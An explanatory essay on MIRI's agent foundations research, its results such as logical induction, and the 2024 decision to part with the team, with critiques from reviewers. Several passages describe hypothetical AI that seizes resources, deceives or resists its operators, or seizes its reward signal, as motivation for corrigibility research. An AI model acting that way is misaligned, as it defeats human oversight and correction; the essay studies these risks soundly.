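# The dispute over whether agent foundations research was abandoned too early

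## What agent foundations research set out to do

Agent foundations is a branch of artificial intelligence research that uses mathematics to work out what an agent is, how it should reason and decide, and when its goals stay stable. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess program, a person or a future machine that runs a laboratory. The work belongs to AI alignment, the attempt to get AI systems to pursue what their makers or humanity intend, even when the systems are more capable than people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley founded in 2000, started the programme and led it from 2013. MIRI parted with its Agent Foundations team in June 2024, and researchers still disagree about whether it stopped too soon.

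MIRI first stated the agenda publicly in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), which accompanied an overview paper and six supporting papers, one for each problem area. MIRI added "agent foundations" to the overview's title only in July 2016, to distinguish this agenda from a second one it planned to pursue in parallel.

### The case for theory before practice

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein argued that nearly every goal is easier to reach with more resources. A machine much smarter than people would therefore have reason, by default, to take resources that people use, and to deceive or resist anyone who tried to correct it. Good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence that such a machine was safe. As a small-scale illustration, they cited a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used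 a genetic algorithm (a program that evolves designs by variation and selection) to make an oscillator. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found that design in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal understanding of why a system should behave well. For this, designers need to know precisely what problem the system is supposed to solve and why this particular system can be expected to solve it. The first part was theoretical work that could start at once, while the second had to wait for practical designs of smarter-than-human machines.

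Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last, and no move in chess does. In 1950 Shannon showed what Poe had missed by describing chess as a tree of positions that a program searches by backtracking. No computer can build the whole tree, but a programmer who understands it can explain why a given shortcut ought to work. Without that understanding, the programmer would have little more than a feeling that the shortcut plays well.

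They conceded that application has often come before theory, and that someone might build a smarter-than-human system out of poorly understood heuristics, but they claimed that anyone would then be unlikely to manage to align it. They also reported an objection that decision theory and the other topics sounded like general AI theory with no special bearing on safety. They answered that such theory might help all designers somewhat but would help designers of aligned systems markedly more, because those designers have to justify confidence in what they build. This answer relies on the chess analogy, but chess is an easier case because its rules define winning in advance. For a general agent, defining success is a large part of the difficulty.

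Soares and Fallenstein used the same reasoning to choose problems for their list. They looked for problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that bore specifically on alignment, and that nobody could safely hand over to an AI system. They left out program verification, which is proving that software meets its specification, because an active community already worked on it, though it matters a great deal for reliability.

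### Agents outside their world and agents inside it

Theorists already had a precise picture of an ideal agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates it with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the screen and presses buttons, and the game is a function from button presses to pictures. He is clever enough to hold every possible game in his head, so his only uncertainty is which one he is playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

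The exact version of Alexei is AIXI, a mathematical agent that Marcus Hutter devised in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, and gives a program of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−ℓ) so that simpler environments count more. It discards the programs that its observations contradict and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Under some assumptions, it provably does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI is uncomputable, so it can't be part of any environment it considers.

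Demski and Garrabrant's other character, Emmy, lives inside the environment that she is trying to improve. She has no separate input and output channels, and her choices are themselves facts about the world. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store a complete model of it. Bayesian reasoning, the standard method, starts from a large collection of possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with observation. Because Emmy's collection does not contain the true world, many of the method's guarantees fail. She can also alter herself, and needs to be sure that the alterations leave her goals intact. She is made of parts, and one of them may start pursuing a goal of its own. Embedded agency is the study of agents like Emmy, which include any agent that people could actually build.

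### The problems on the list

Any agent that plans must reason about consequences of its knowledge that it has not had time to work out. Soares and Fallenstein gave the example of a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, with one chute where a ball enters and two where it might leave. Someone could know every part of the machine and still not know which chute the ball will come out of. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it assumes a reasoner knows all the consequences of every hypothesis. This is called logical uncertainty, and its clearest case is uncertainty about unproved mathematical statements.

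Decision theory, the study of which action is best given what one wants, runs into problems when others can predict or copy the agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When a program plays this game against an exact copy of itself, ordinary causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed, because neither player can physically influence the other, and recommends betrayal. But the two programs must make the same move, so both betray and end up worse off than if neither had. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that accounts for this logical link and specifies how far it extends, including whether a program still counts as a copy if someone has rewritten it in another language or if it makes the same move only 98% of the time. They thought this mattered in practice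 because real agents constantly deal with others who act on decent predictions of them.

Demski and Garrabrant's five-and-ten problem shows how an agent's knowledge of itself can interfere with its choices. The agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten, then working out what would happen if it took the five means conditioning on an event of probability zero, and the calculation returns 0/0. An agent that reasons by proof may end up taking the five. Suppose its program searches for a proof that "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0", takes the five if it finds one, and otherwise takes the ten. If a proof existed, the agent would take the five. It would then be false that the agent takes the ten, and in logic a false premise implies anything, including that the agent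 gets 0. A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true, and by Löb's theorem that is enough for a proof to exist. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the five, so a longer search leads to the worse choice.

Any agent that improves itself or builds another agent faces the problem of whether to trust its successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff observed in 2013 that if an agent could work out everything its successor would do, the successor could not be smarter than the agent itself. An agent building a smarter successor therefore has to trust it on general grounds. The natural argument is that the successor reasons as the agent does, and the agent's reasoning is sound. Formal logic obstructs this argument because a sufficiently strong formal system cannot prove its own consistency. The attempt to overcome this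 obstacle became the research on tiling, the preservation of chosen properties from one agent to the next.

People who build a machine smarter than themselves are in the same position as the agent. They would like it to be corrigible, meaning that it lets them correct it. A toy version of this problem is to find preferences under which an agent shuts down when someone presses a button but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. The builders would also like the machine to learn what they value from examples. This is difficult because a system trained on pictures of happy people labelled "good" may infer that people want many human-shaped dolls with happy faces.

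An agent that is part of the world it reasons about faces further difficulties. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, the basis of AIXI, covers all computable environments. An embedded agent should consider only environments that contain it, and no one had defined that set. Goals are also hard to specify. Soares and Fallenstein imagined telling a machine to increase the amount of diamond in the world, with "diamond" specified as an arrangement of atoms. If the machine's best model of physics turns out to be quantum mechanics, it is unclear what in that model counts as an atom. Demski and Garrabrant added the hazard that an agent's internal parts may have their own aims. An agent that wants to save the world may need money and set up a subsystem that pursues only money. The subsystem can then propose plans that look merely profitable but are ruinous.

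### Logical induction

The programme's best-known theorem came from work on how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple example to show why ordinary probability theory cannot handle such claims. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and the laws of probability require that a claim be at least as likely as anything that implies it. A perfect Bayesian must then be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, but nobody who has not computed the digit is that sure.

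"Logical Induction" treats beliefs as prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and a reasoner who will buy or sell that share at 75 cents on day n believes the sentence with probability 75% on that day. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published everything provable in at most n characters. Traders watch the prices and place orders. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are not, where its holdings are valued each day under every assignment of true and false that the published theorems still allow. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed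 power of n.

Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the trader is down 50 cents for each day that has passed. After that, every share costs 50 cents and pays a dollar, so the trader's profit grows without limit and the market fails the criterion. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. If "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is, a trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents has spent $5 on shares that must be worth at least $10.

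Traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices, because otherwise there might be no price at which the market could settle. For a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, a trader could buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 or above, leaving no stable price. If orders change continuously, then somewhere between a price at which the trader buys and a price at which it sells, there is one at which it does neither, and the market can settle there.

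Garrabrant and colleagues' main theorem is that for any process of publishing theorems, some computable sequence of beliefs satisfies the criterion. They proved it by constructing one. Their algorithm considers more traders each day from a list of all efficient traders. It caps each trader's losses, gives later traders less weight, and merges them into a single trading firm. On day n, it searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars however the truth turns out. The firm therefore gains less than one dollar in total, so it cannot exploit the market. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so no efficient trader can.

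Most of the proofs that the prices reflect good reasoning show that a market without the property in question would let some trader profit without limit. For example, if a price swung forever between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so prices must settle. Similar arguments show that the settled prices obey the laws of probability, with theorems priced at $1 and refuted sentences at $0.

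The more surprising results concern beliefs held before any proof arrives. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Let the nth sentence be the claim that the program outputs one of these numbers on input n. The market's price for the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the program would take to run. If nobody can efficiently predict some far-off digits of π, the market learns to assign a 10% probability to each being a 7. It also develops accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs and learns to trust its future beliefs over its present ones. Garrabrant and colleagues had collected seventeen properties that they or earlier writers thought a good reasoner should have. They designed the algorithm to have two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more followed. This is better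 evidence than twelve separate successes would have been that the criterion captures something real about reasoning under limited time.

Efficiency was one of the desired properties the algorithm lacked, and "Logical Induction" called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The paper gave no running time, which depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices. To set one day's prices, the algorithm tries candidate sets of prices until one passes, testing each against every relevant assignment of true and false to the sentences that the firm trades. Fifty sentences can have more than a thousand trillion such assignments.

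The other limit applies to every logical inductor, so faster hardware or a cleverer search would not remove it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no computable function can give, for every theorem, a day after which its price will stay within a chosen distance of $1. Such a function would make it possible to decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no algorithm can do.

### Other results, and what a usable theory would have had to deliver

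MIRI's researchers also published on the other problems. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed that an agent treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would turn out best. Under this rule, a program playing its own copy cooperates. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which MIRI (2020) counted among its most interesting public work of that year, let the boundary between agent and environment depend on how one chooses to divide up a situation, instead of assuming that the boundary is fixed. In 2021 Garrabrant followed this with finite factored sets, a method for inferring the order of events from the pattern of independence among them, without taking a list of variables as given.

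In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein asked for definitions good enough to judge real systems by, not for software that someone could install in an AI system to make it safe. For decision theory, they wanted a formula that takes a description of an environment, an agent inside it and a set of preferences, and returns the best available action. For world-models, they wanted a way to score agents on what happens in the world. Hutter's framework scores agents on the rewards they observe, so an agent may score well simply by seizing control of its own reward signal. For corrigibility, they wanted a kind of reasoning that gives an agent no incentive to deceive its operators, because an agent that is only penalized for deception has reason to look for deceptions that the penalty's wording does not cover.

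By this standard, slowness alone does not disqualify logical induction, any more than the size of the full game tree disqualifies Shannon's account of chess. The doubt is whether logical induction can be simplified into something practical. A programmer can cut the chess tree off at a few moves' depth and still have a program that plays. Garrabrant and colleagues noted that admitting only quicker traders would give a "dumber" inductor with a better running time, but its guarantees would still describe only what happens eventually, while an engineer wants to know how a particular system will behave next week. The algorithm also has no method for selecting which questions to work on, so it cannot by itself determine what an agent should do.

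The theory only had to be developed enough to justify trust in the first smarter-than-human systems, and it had to be ready before anyone built one. Soares and Fallenstein expected that people might hand much of the remaining research to those early systems if they could trust the systems' work, so they wanted to concentrate on what was necessary to build a minimal system of that kind. They thought such systems were possibly decades away and accepted that early work might turn out to be irrelevant, but they thought making no preparations was the larger risk.

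## What MIRI's leaders decided, and their reasons

By 2024, Nate Soares, MIRI's president and a co-author of its 2014 agenda, doubted that agent foundations would produce significant results in time, and MIRI parted with the team that worked on it. MIRI had changed its main line of work twice since 2014. During that period it also lost hope in a different research project, a judgment that is easy to mistake for one about agent foundations.

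### The choice of mathematics in 2013

MIRI once did research, trained people in rational thinking, and ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. By April 2013, as MIRI (2013) explained in its strategy for the year, a separate organisation had taken over the training and Singularity University had acquired the conference. After dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than twenty outsiders, MIRI decided to put less effort into public outreach and turn its research towards the mathematics of "Friendly AI", its term for a self-improving AI that stably keeps humane values.

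MIRI doubted that more outreach would achieve much. Research centres at Oxford and Cambridge, which had more prestige than MIRI, were also starting to speak publicly about the subject.

MIRI chose mathematics over other research for practical reasons. Some open problems were philosophical, such as how to extrapolate human values, and nobody yet knew how to state them precisely. Others were already mathematical, such as the obstacle that Löb's theorem creates for an agent that modifies itself. MIRI hoped that people would eventually turn all the philosophical problems into mathematical ones, as Shannon had done for information. It started with the mathematical ones because very few people could do good philosophical or strategic work on AI risk, and because a mathematician can work on a well-stated problem without sharing MIRI's view of the future. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, had commented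 on a draft of one MIRI result within hours of its appearing online. These reasons concern what MIRI could get done and who would notice, and they leave open whether the mathematical problems mattered most for a safe AI. Soares and Fallenstein tried to make that case a year later.

In an October 2013 discussion with a grant-making foundation, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, a speaker gave a further reason for the change: "we need to start making technical progress since no one else will". The speaker also expected some insights about strategy to come only from doing the technical work.

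When the programme began, MIRI planned workshops of roughly four to eight people at about $5,000 each. It preferred not to hire until it knew which formats produced results.

### The 2017 research push and "largely failed"

In 2017 MIRI shifted its main effort to a more engineering-heavy project, while continuing its agent foundations research. Soares later described the aim as finding practical new foundations for AI that people could align, without depending on gradient descent. Most modern AI is trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors, so no one designs the system's reasoning. MIRI instead wanted parts of cognition that would be "very transparent as cognition". It kept most of the work unpublished. In December 2019 it reported "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results.

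A year later, MIRI published Soares's statement that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep putting their main efforts there. He did not know whether the cause was how MIRI had done the work, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. They had lost hope partly because progress was slow. Soares thought alignment researchers were working under a deadline, so a project that moved too slowly should be dropped for one with a real chance of shaping the first highly capable systems. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory behind the project, and some staff kept working on it to try to rescue it.

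Secrecy may have been one failure of execution. Abram Demski, a member of the Agent Foundations team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that secretive research lacks the feedback that public research gets. He thought this slowed the work significantly, though some people at MIRI disagreed. He was describing his experience at MIRI in general, so his remark supports one of Soares's three explanations but doesn't settle which was right.

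In its December 2020 newsletter, MIRI said it was scaling back "these research directions", meaning those it had begun in 2017. One reader nevertheless took this to mean that MIRI was giving up on its approach to agent foundations. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI was still pursuing agent foundations and embedded agency, and was scaling back only the newer work. The reader answered that by "agent foundations" they had meant any research into the basis of agency. In that broad sense, MIRI had dropped the approach it thought most promising, but it had not dropped the 2014 agent foundations agenda or its successor.

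Agent foundations did not become a priority again. MIRI later said that over the next two years it gave "smaller-scale support" to both programmes while it looked for more promising plans. The Agent Foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

### Policy before research

MIRI announced new leadership in October 2023. Malo Bourgon, its long-serving chief operating officer, became chief executive, Soares moved from executive director to president, and Yudkowsky became chair of the board. MIRI (2023) also said it would keep supporting technical research, but that this was "no longer our top priority, at least for the foreseeable future". Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he, at least, had not seen many hopeful paths. He said growing public attention to AI had changed that somewhat, and he thought Bourgon was better placed to use it.

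The three men disagreed about which technical research was most promising, so the board gave each of them a budget to fund research of his choice, in addition to what MIRI funded as a whole. A line of work could therefore depend on whether particular leaders believed in it.

Bourgon set out the full strategy in January 2024. MIRI now had three objectives: to make major governments more likely to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, to get a wide audience to understand why, and to continue a portfolio of research. The halt would last until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of the hands of malicious or careless users. Policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

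MIRI's case started from the judgement that humanity's understanding of how to align smarter-than-human systems was "vastly lower than what's likely to be required", even with MIRI's own work included. MIRI also thought that most researchers in the field were either working on topics other than the core difficulties or assuming those difficulties away. Both claims are about how far the field still had to go, and could be true even if it produced good theorems every year.

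The speed of AI development made that distance look worse. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI language models behind ChatGPT, impressed some people at MIRI more than they had expected, and made it seem more plausible to them that someone could build a world-destroying system with few or no further advances in algorithms. In an autumn 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median estimate was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years.

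MIRI was also surprised by how people outside the field responded. It had aimed most of its outreach at technical audiences. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote an article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum, which Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

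All of this is evidence that people would listen, but it is much weaker evidence that governments would agree to a halt, and MIRI did not claim otherwise. "Policy efforts like this seem very unlikely to save us", Bourgon wrote, but every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work. The decision therefore depended on how unlikely technical research was to succeed. When MIRI (2024) posted the strategy on LessWrong, an online forum that many alignment researchers use, a staff member said they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time.

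One reader of that post had argued with MIRI since 2011 that it was overconfident about solving alignment quickly. The reader thought MIRI was probably overconfident again, this time about how hard the problem was. The earlier error is a reason to distrust MIRI's certainty, but it doesn't show whether the present estimate of the difficulty is too high or too low. The reader put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about one half, and thought that more than enough to justify a pause. One could therefore reject MIRI's estimate of the difficulty and still support much of its policy.

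Soares and Yudkowsky had a more radical reason for turning away from present research, given in a footnote to the strategy. Both believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at humanity's current level of cognitive ability. They wanted humanity to pursue cognitive enhancement instead, for example by "uploading" (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer), and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Soares also thought that this path was far less risky, and that regulators could more easily judge whether it had succeeded than whether a new kind of AI was safe.

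Someone who thinks only that the deadline is too close should want researchers to resume or carry on once a halt removes it, but someone who thinks that present-day people are not clever enough has less reason to fund them even then. MIRI did not adopt the latter view as an organisation, and noted that its staff had different levels of hope about technical research. The view also did not lead MIRI to a new research programme. When asked whether MIRI would support projects in cognitive enhancement, a MIRI respondent thought it unlikely that MIRI should work on them directly and preferred to encourage others.

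Several readers objected that enhancement was too slow to help. One thought uploading was many decades away, while dangerous AI was probably only a few years away. This is a strong objection to pursuing enhancement instead of a halt, but Soares and Yudkowsky wanted both, and a long enough halt would give enhancement time to arrive before dangerous AI.

In April 2024, Harlan Stewart, who had recently joined MIRI's communications team, explained in its newsletter that MIRI had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments. He also announced a new technical AI governance team, which would study how regulation of advanced AI could work in practice.

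### The notice of June 2024

MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that the Agent Foundations team, "including Scott Garrabrant and others", would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had originally set up and "sponsored" the team. AI capabilities had since advanced rapidly, and the two had become "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes" and had moved on to other priorities.

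This wording is narrower than "largely failed". It attributes the loss of hope to two named people and limits their doubt to a type of work and a period of time. "Increasingly pessimistic" also implies that they had been pessimistic for some time and had become more so.

MIRI's leaders considered alternatives, including giving the team a different focus and making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, but concluded that parting ways "made the most sense". They praised the team for "some stellar work" and for making a real attempt at one of the most important problems facing humanity.

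Demski said more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy. He said that taking part in the process that led to this decision, and then applying for grants and jobs, took up much of his research time in the first half of 2024. His account is consistent with MIRI's, but it shows that the decision took months and that the team was involved in it.

### Bad, late or out of place

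An organisation might end a research programme because the research is bad, because it will not finish in time, or because it no longer suits the organisation's work. MIRI's public statements support some of these explanations much more than others.

MIRI never said that agent foundations research was bad. The closest it came was its January 2024 remark that progress, including at MIRI, had been small relative to what was needed, and that remark covered all of MIRI's alignment research. The compliments in the June notice do not prove much, because organisations usually praise departing staff. Two other remarks carry more weight because nobody had to make them. A MIRI staff member who defended the decision on LessWrong still considered the existence of agent foundations research "net-positive", and Demski reported that several people, some of them inside MIRI, had advised him to keep doing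 roughly what he had been doing.

The claim about time is the one MIRI made outright, first about the whole field in January 2024 and then about agent foundations in June. In January, MIRI said technical work would probably not bear fruit in time unless policy gave researchers more time, which was what the policy MIRI was pursuing was meant to do. Late in 2024, MIRI (2024) again said that alignment research at MIRI and elsewhere had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It dated the scaling back of its "alignment research program" to late 2020 and 2021 without distinguishing the 2017 research push from agent foundations, so a reader of this summary alone could easily conclude that one judgement had ended both.

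MIRI's decisions imply that the team no longer suited it, though MIRI did not say so in those words. Once policy and communications ranked first, a group of theorists working on their own questions needed a new justification. The leaders considered giving the team another focus, which suggests that its existing one was part of the difficulty. Money was probably not decisive. MIRI expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, after spending about $5.6 million that year. But its leaders did not have those figures in June. Earlier in the year they had expected the reserve to fall below two years' spending, and they were unsure whether donors who had supported research would also pay for policy.

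### Dissent within MIRI

Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI had hired in 2023 to manage its research, recorded her disagreement in a footnote to the January 2024 strategy. She accepted that MIRI could contribute to policy in the short term, but thought its greater long-term advantage was in research. She thought it should keep a substantial focus there and hire more empirical researchers. She did not expect much success with regulation in the following one to three years, and expected more in that time from influencing decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus about the risks.

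Thiergart wanted MIRI to do technical work that could support regulation, such as research on safety standards and on how to measure whether a system meets them, rather than continue agent foundations unchanged. She suggested, among other things, drawing on the team's experience to produce theoretical frameworks for this purpose. MIRI partly followed her advice. By April she was one of the first two members of its technical governance team, which MIRI hoped to expand to between five and eight people by the end of the year. MIRI did not follow her advice for the theorists, who left in June.

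In the LessWrong discussion of the strategy, a MIRI staff member noted that some colleagues were much more optimistic about alignment than Soares. MIRI therefore followed the estimate of its most influential leaders, and it had said in 2023 that Yudkowsky's views carried great weight in setting its direction.

In 2025 a MIRI employee told a possible donor, who had asked which past projects had succeeded, that the Agent Foundations team seemed like "a slam dunk at the time". The employee wrote that the team had produced a great deal of good research and that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI, but stressed that this was a personal opinion and not MIRI's position. The same reply described another research push, which the employee dated to 2020 and 2021, as the right bet even though it had produced essentially nothing. The employee therefore credited agent foundations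 with good results as well as a good initial decision. The employee had an interest in MIRI's reputation and was answering a question about whether to give it money. But the praise was also hard to reconcile with the 2024 decision, which gave the employee a reason not to volunteer it. The words "at the time" are consistent with the view that the programme was worth starting but no longer worth funding.

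### The sponsorship that MIRI refused

Under fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives donations on behalf of a project without its own legal organisation, and usually handles its accounts and administration. MIRI cited the research group AI Impacts as an existing example. The proposal for the Agent Foundations team included restricted funding, which could go only to that team. The theorists could then have looked for their own donors, and MIRI would not have had to pay for work its leaders had lost confidence in.

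When MIRI posted the June notice on LessWrong, one reader questioned why it had stopped supporting agent foundations research. The reader argued that since MIRI was calling for a halt to gain time, it ought to support research on the problems that the time was for. A staff member answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it themselves. MIRI remained open to projects that would help only if a halt happened and to projects that would help without one. It would consider a promising project that suited MIRI or was unlikely to exist anywhere else.

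The reply explains why MIRI would not pay for the team. It explains less well why MIRI would not host the team on other people's money, which requires far less hope for the research. A sponsor is legally responsible for the project and must spend staff time on it, and outsiders may mistake the project's work for the sponsor's own. MIRI did not cite these drawbacks in public, so they are only possible reasons for its decision.

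Some outsiders thought the separation would be good for the researchers. One commenter at first considered it a very bad move and drafted an open letter against it, arguing that the theory should be ready if AI systems became able to speed up research. The commenter changed position after talking with the team, reasoning that an organisation dedicated to agent foundations could raise its own money, manage itself and set its own agenda, whereas at MIRI the researchers worked inside an institution that "was not hopeful about their work". Another reader pointed out that MIRI's campaign for a halt was controversial. Researchers with no tie to MIRI might win support from funders who disagreed with its politics, and MIRI could speak more freely without the researchers.

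Fiscal sponsorship could also have provided much of the independence that these arguments favour, since the group would have chosen its own work and found its own donors. A complete break also distanced the group from MIRI's reputation and doubts, but it left the researchers without an administrative home during the months when they most needed one. The commenter who had changed position was already helping them look for a new sponsor and expected this to work for most of the individuals, but the team had not settled on a leader or a common agenda. The most likely short-term arrangement was an umbrella organisation that would host them as individual researchers. A little over a month after leaving, Demski had not secured funding and had opened a Patreon page where people could pay for his research directly through small, regular donations.

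## The view that the method itself was at fault

MIRI's leaders doubted that agent foundations research would succeed in time. Some critics doubt that it would have succeeded even with more time, because its researchers have no way to check their theory against real systems. If these critics are right, the programme should have ended sooner, and a halt in AI development would not help, because extra years would only produce more theorems that might not describe real machines.

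On this view, people can learn about real AI from a theory of idealised agents only if real AI resembles those agents. The leading AI systems are neural networks, which may have no clear goal, no consistent beliefs, and nothing that matches the theory's idea of a decision. Scientists would normally test the resemblance by experiment. If theorists run no experiments, a mistaken definition can survive indefinitely, because the theorems that follow from it are still valid mathematics.

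This argument assumes only that nobody has shown that neural networks are like idealised agents, not that they are unlike them. It applies to any untested theory, including newer ones such as Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism and John Wentworth's natural latents, which also face separate objections.

### The reviews of 2016

Outsiders made parts of this argument long before MIRI changed course. In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to give MIRI. It asked for MIRI's most noteworthy recent results and received five, all from agent foundations. Four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, reviewed the papers, as did seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda would make AI safer.

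The foundation concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research the foundation might fund. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. Its advisers were more confident that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Half of that time has now passed and deep learning has produced all the leading systems, so this condition looks more likely to be met than it did then. The foundation had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000.

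Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gives the reviewers' reasons. The paper that impressed them most was by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who had programmed a theorem prover (software that checks mathematical proofs) to reason about proofs in its own logic. An agent that wants to trust its successor faces a similar problem. An external reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project. The reviewer also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on an actual program that updates itself, and urged them to do that next. One of the foundation's advisers also admired the paper but doubted that it mattered, expecting real agents to be heuristic reasoners, which use logic when it helps but do not work by proving theorems.

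The reviews of "Inductive Coherence", a forerunner of logical induction, dealt more directly with testing. The paper gave a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, and these probabilities settle down as the method runs longer. One external reviewer objected that the running time grows doubly exponentially. The simplest function of that kind, 2^(2^n), exceeds four billion when n is 5. The reviewer also suspected that someone who had to stop early could not work out how close the estimate was to its final value. Garrabrant and colleagues soon proved a similar limit for logical inductors. An adviser added that the paper's method could assign certainty today to a claim it had not proved, as long as it eventually corrected itself.

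The same adviser suggested studying a real system instead. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016, estimates its chance of winning from each position. If it can win from one position, it can also win from any position where it can move to that one, and its estimates should reflect this. A researcher can measure whether they do, and whether they improve as the program grows. The adviser cited work on Q-learning, a common method for training a system with rewards, as a model of good research. Researchers had found that Q-learning makes systems overestimate how well they will do, so they devised a correction and showed that it improved performance.

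Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. He used logic as a toy model of reasoning under limited time because mathematicians already had good tools for it. He argued that real agents would rely on heuristics, but that a heuristic approximating a method that fails even in theory would probably fail too. The method's long running time did not trouble him because he had started from Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which cannot run on any computer, and he considered a very slow method progress by comparison.

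This is a good answer to the complaint that real AI will not prove theorems. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about testing, because someone has to examine the real system to establish whether a heuristic approximates a given ideal.

Soares thought the deeper disagreement was about how hard it would be to align AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change what kind of advanced AI people build first. If it could, engineers would build systems that fit the theory, and theorists would not need to describe existing ones. MIRI tried to make this kind of change with its 2017 research push, a separate project. That project's failure leaves the theorists more dependent on their theory fitting neural networks, though it does not show that the theory is wrong.

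The reviews have limits as evidence. No external reviewer saw logical induction, the strongest of the five results, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential. MIRI had also predicted that, whether or not its research had made substantial progress, the reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If that was true, the poor reviews are weak evidence about the quality of the research, and outsiders had neither experiments nor expert opinion to judge it by. Open Philanthropy did not conclude that the work should end, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) recorded a renewed and larger grant of $3.75 million over three years.

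### Dewey's odds and Ngo's doubt

In 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of the part of MIRI's work known as "highly reliable agent design". *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) later called this work one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. Dewey understood its aim as a complete description of good reasoning, derived from axioms. He knew of no case in which anyone had used such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in an actual AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he thought that was a much weaker case for the work than the one MIRI was making. He allowed that one might in theory describe a neural network that learns to predict as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor, but he doubted that the description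 would help anyone understand how the network works or might fail.

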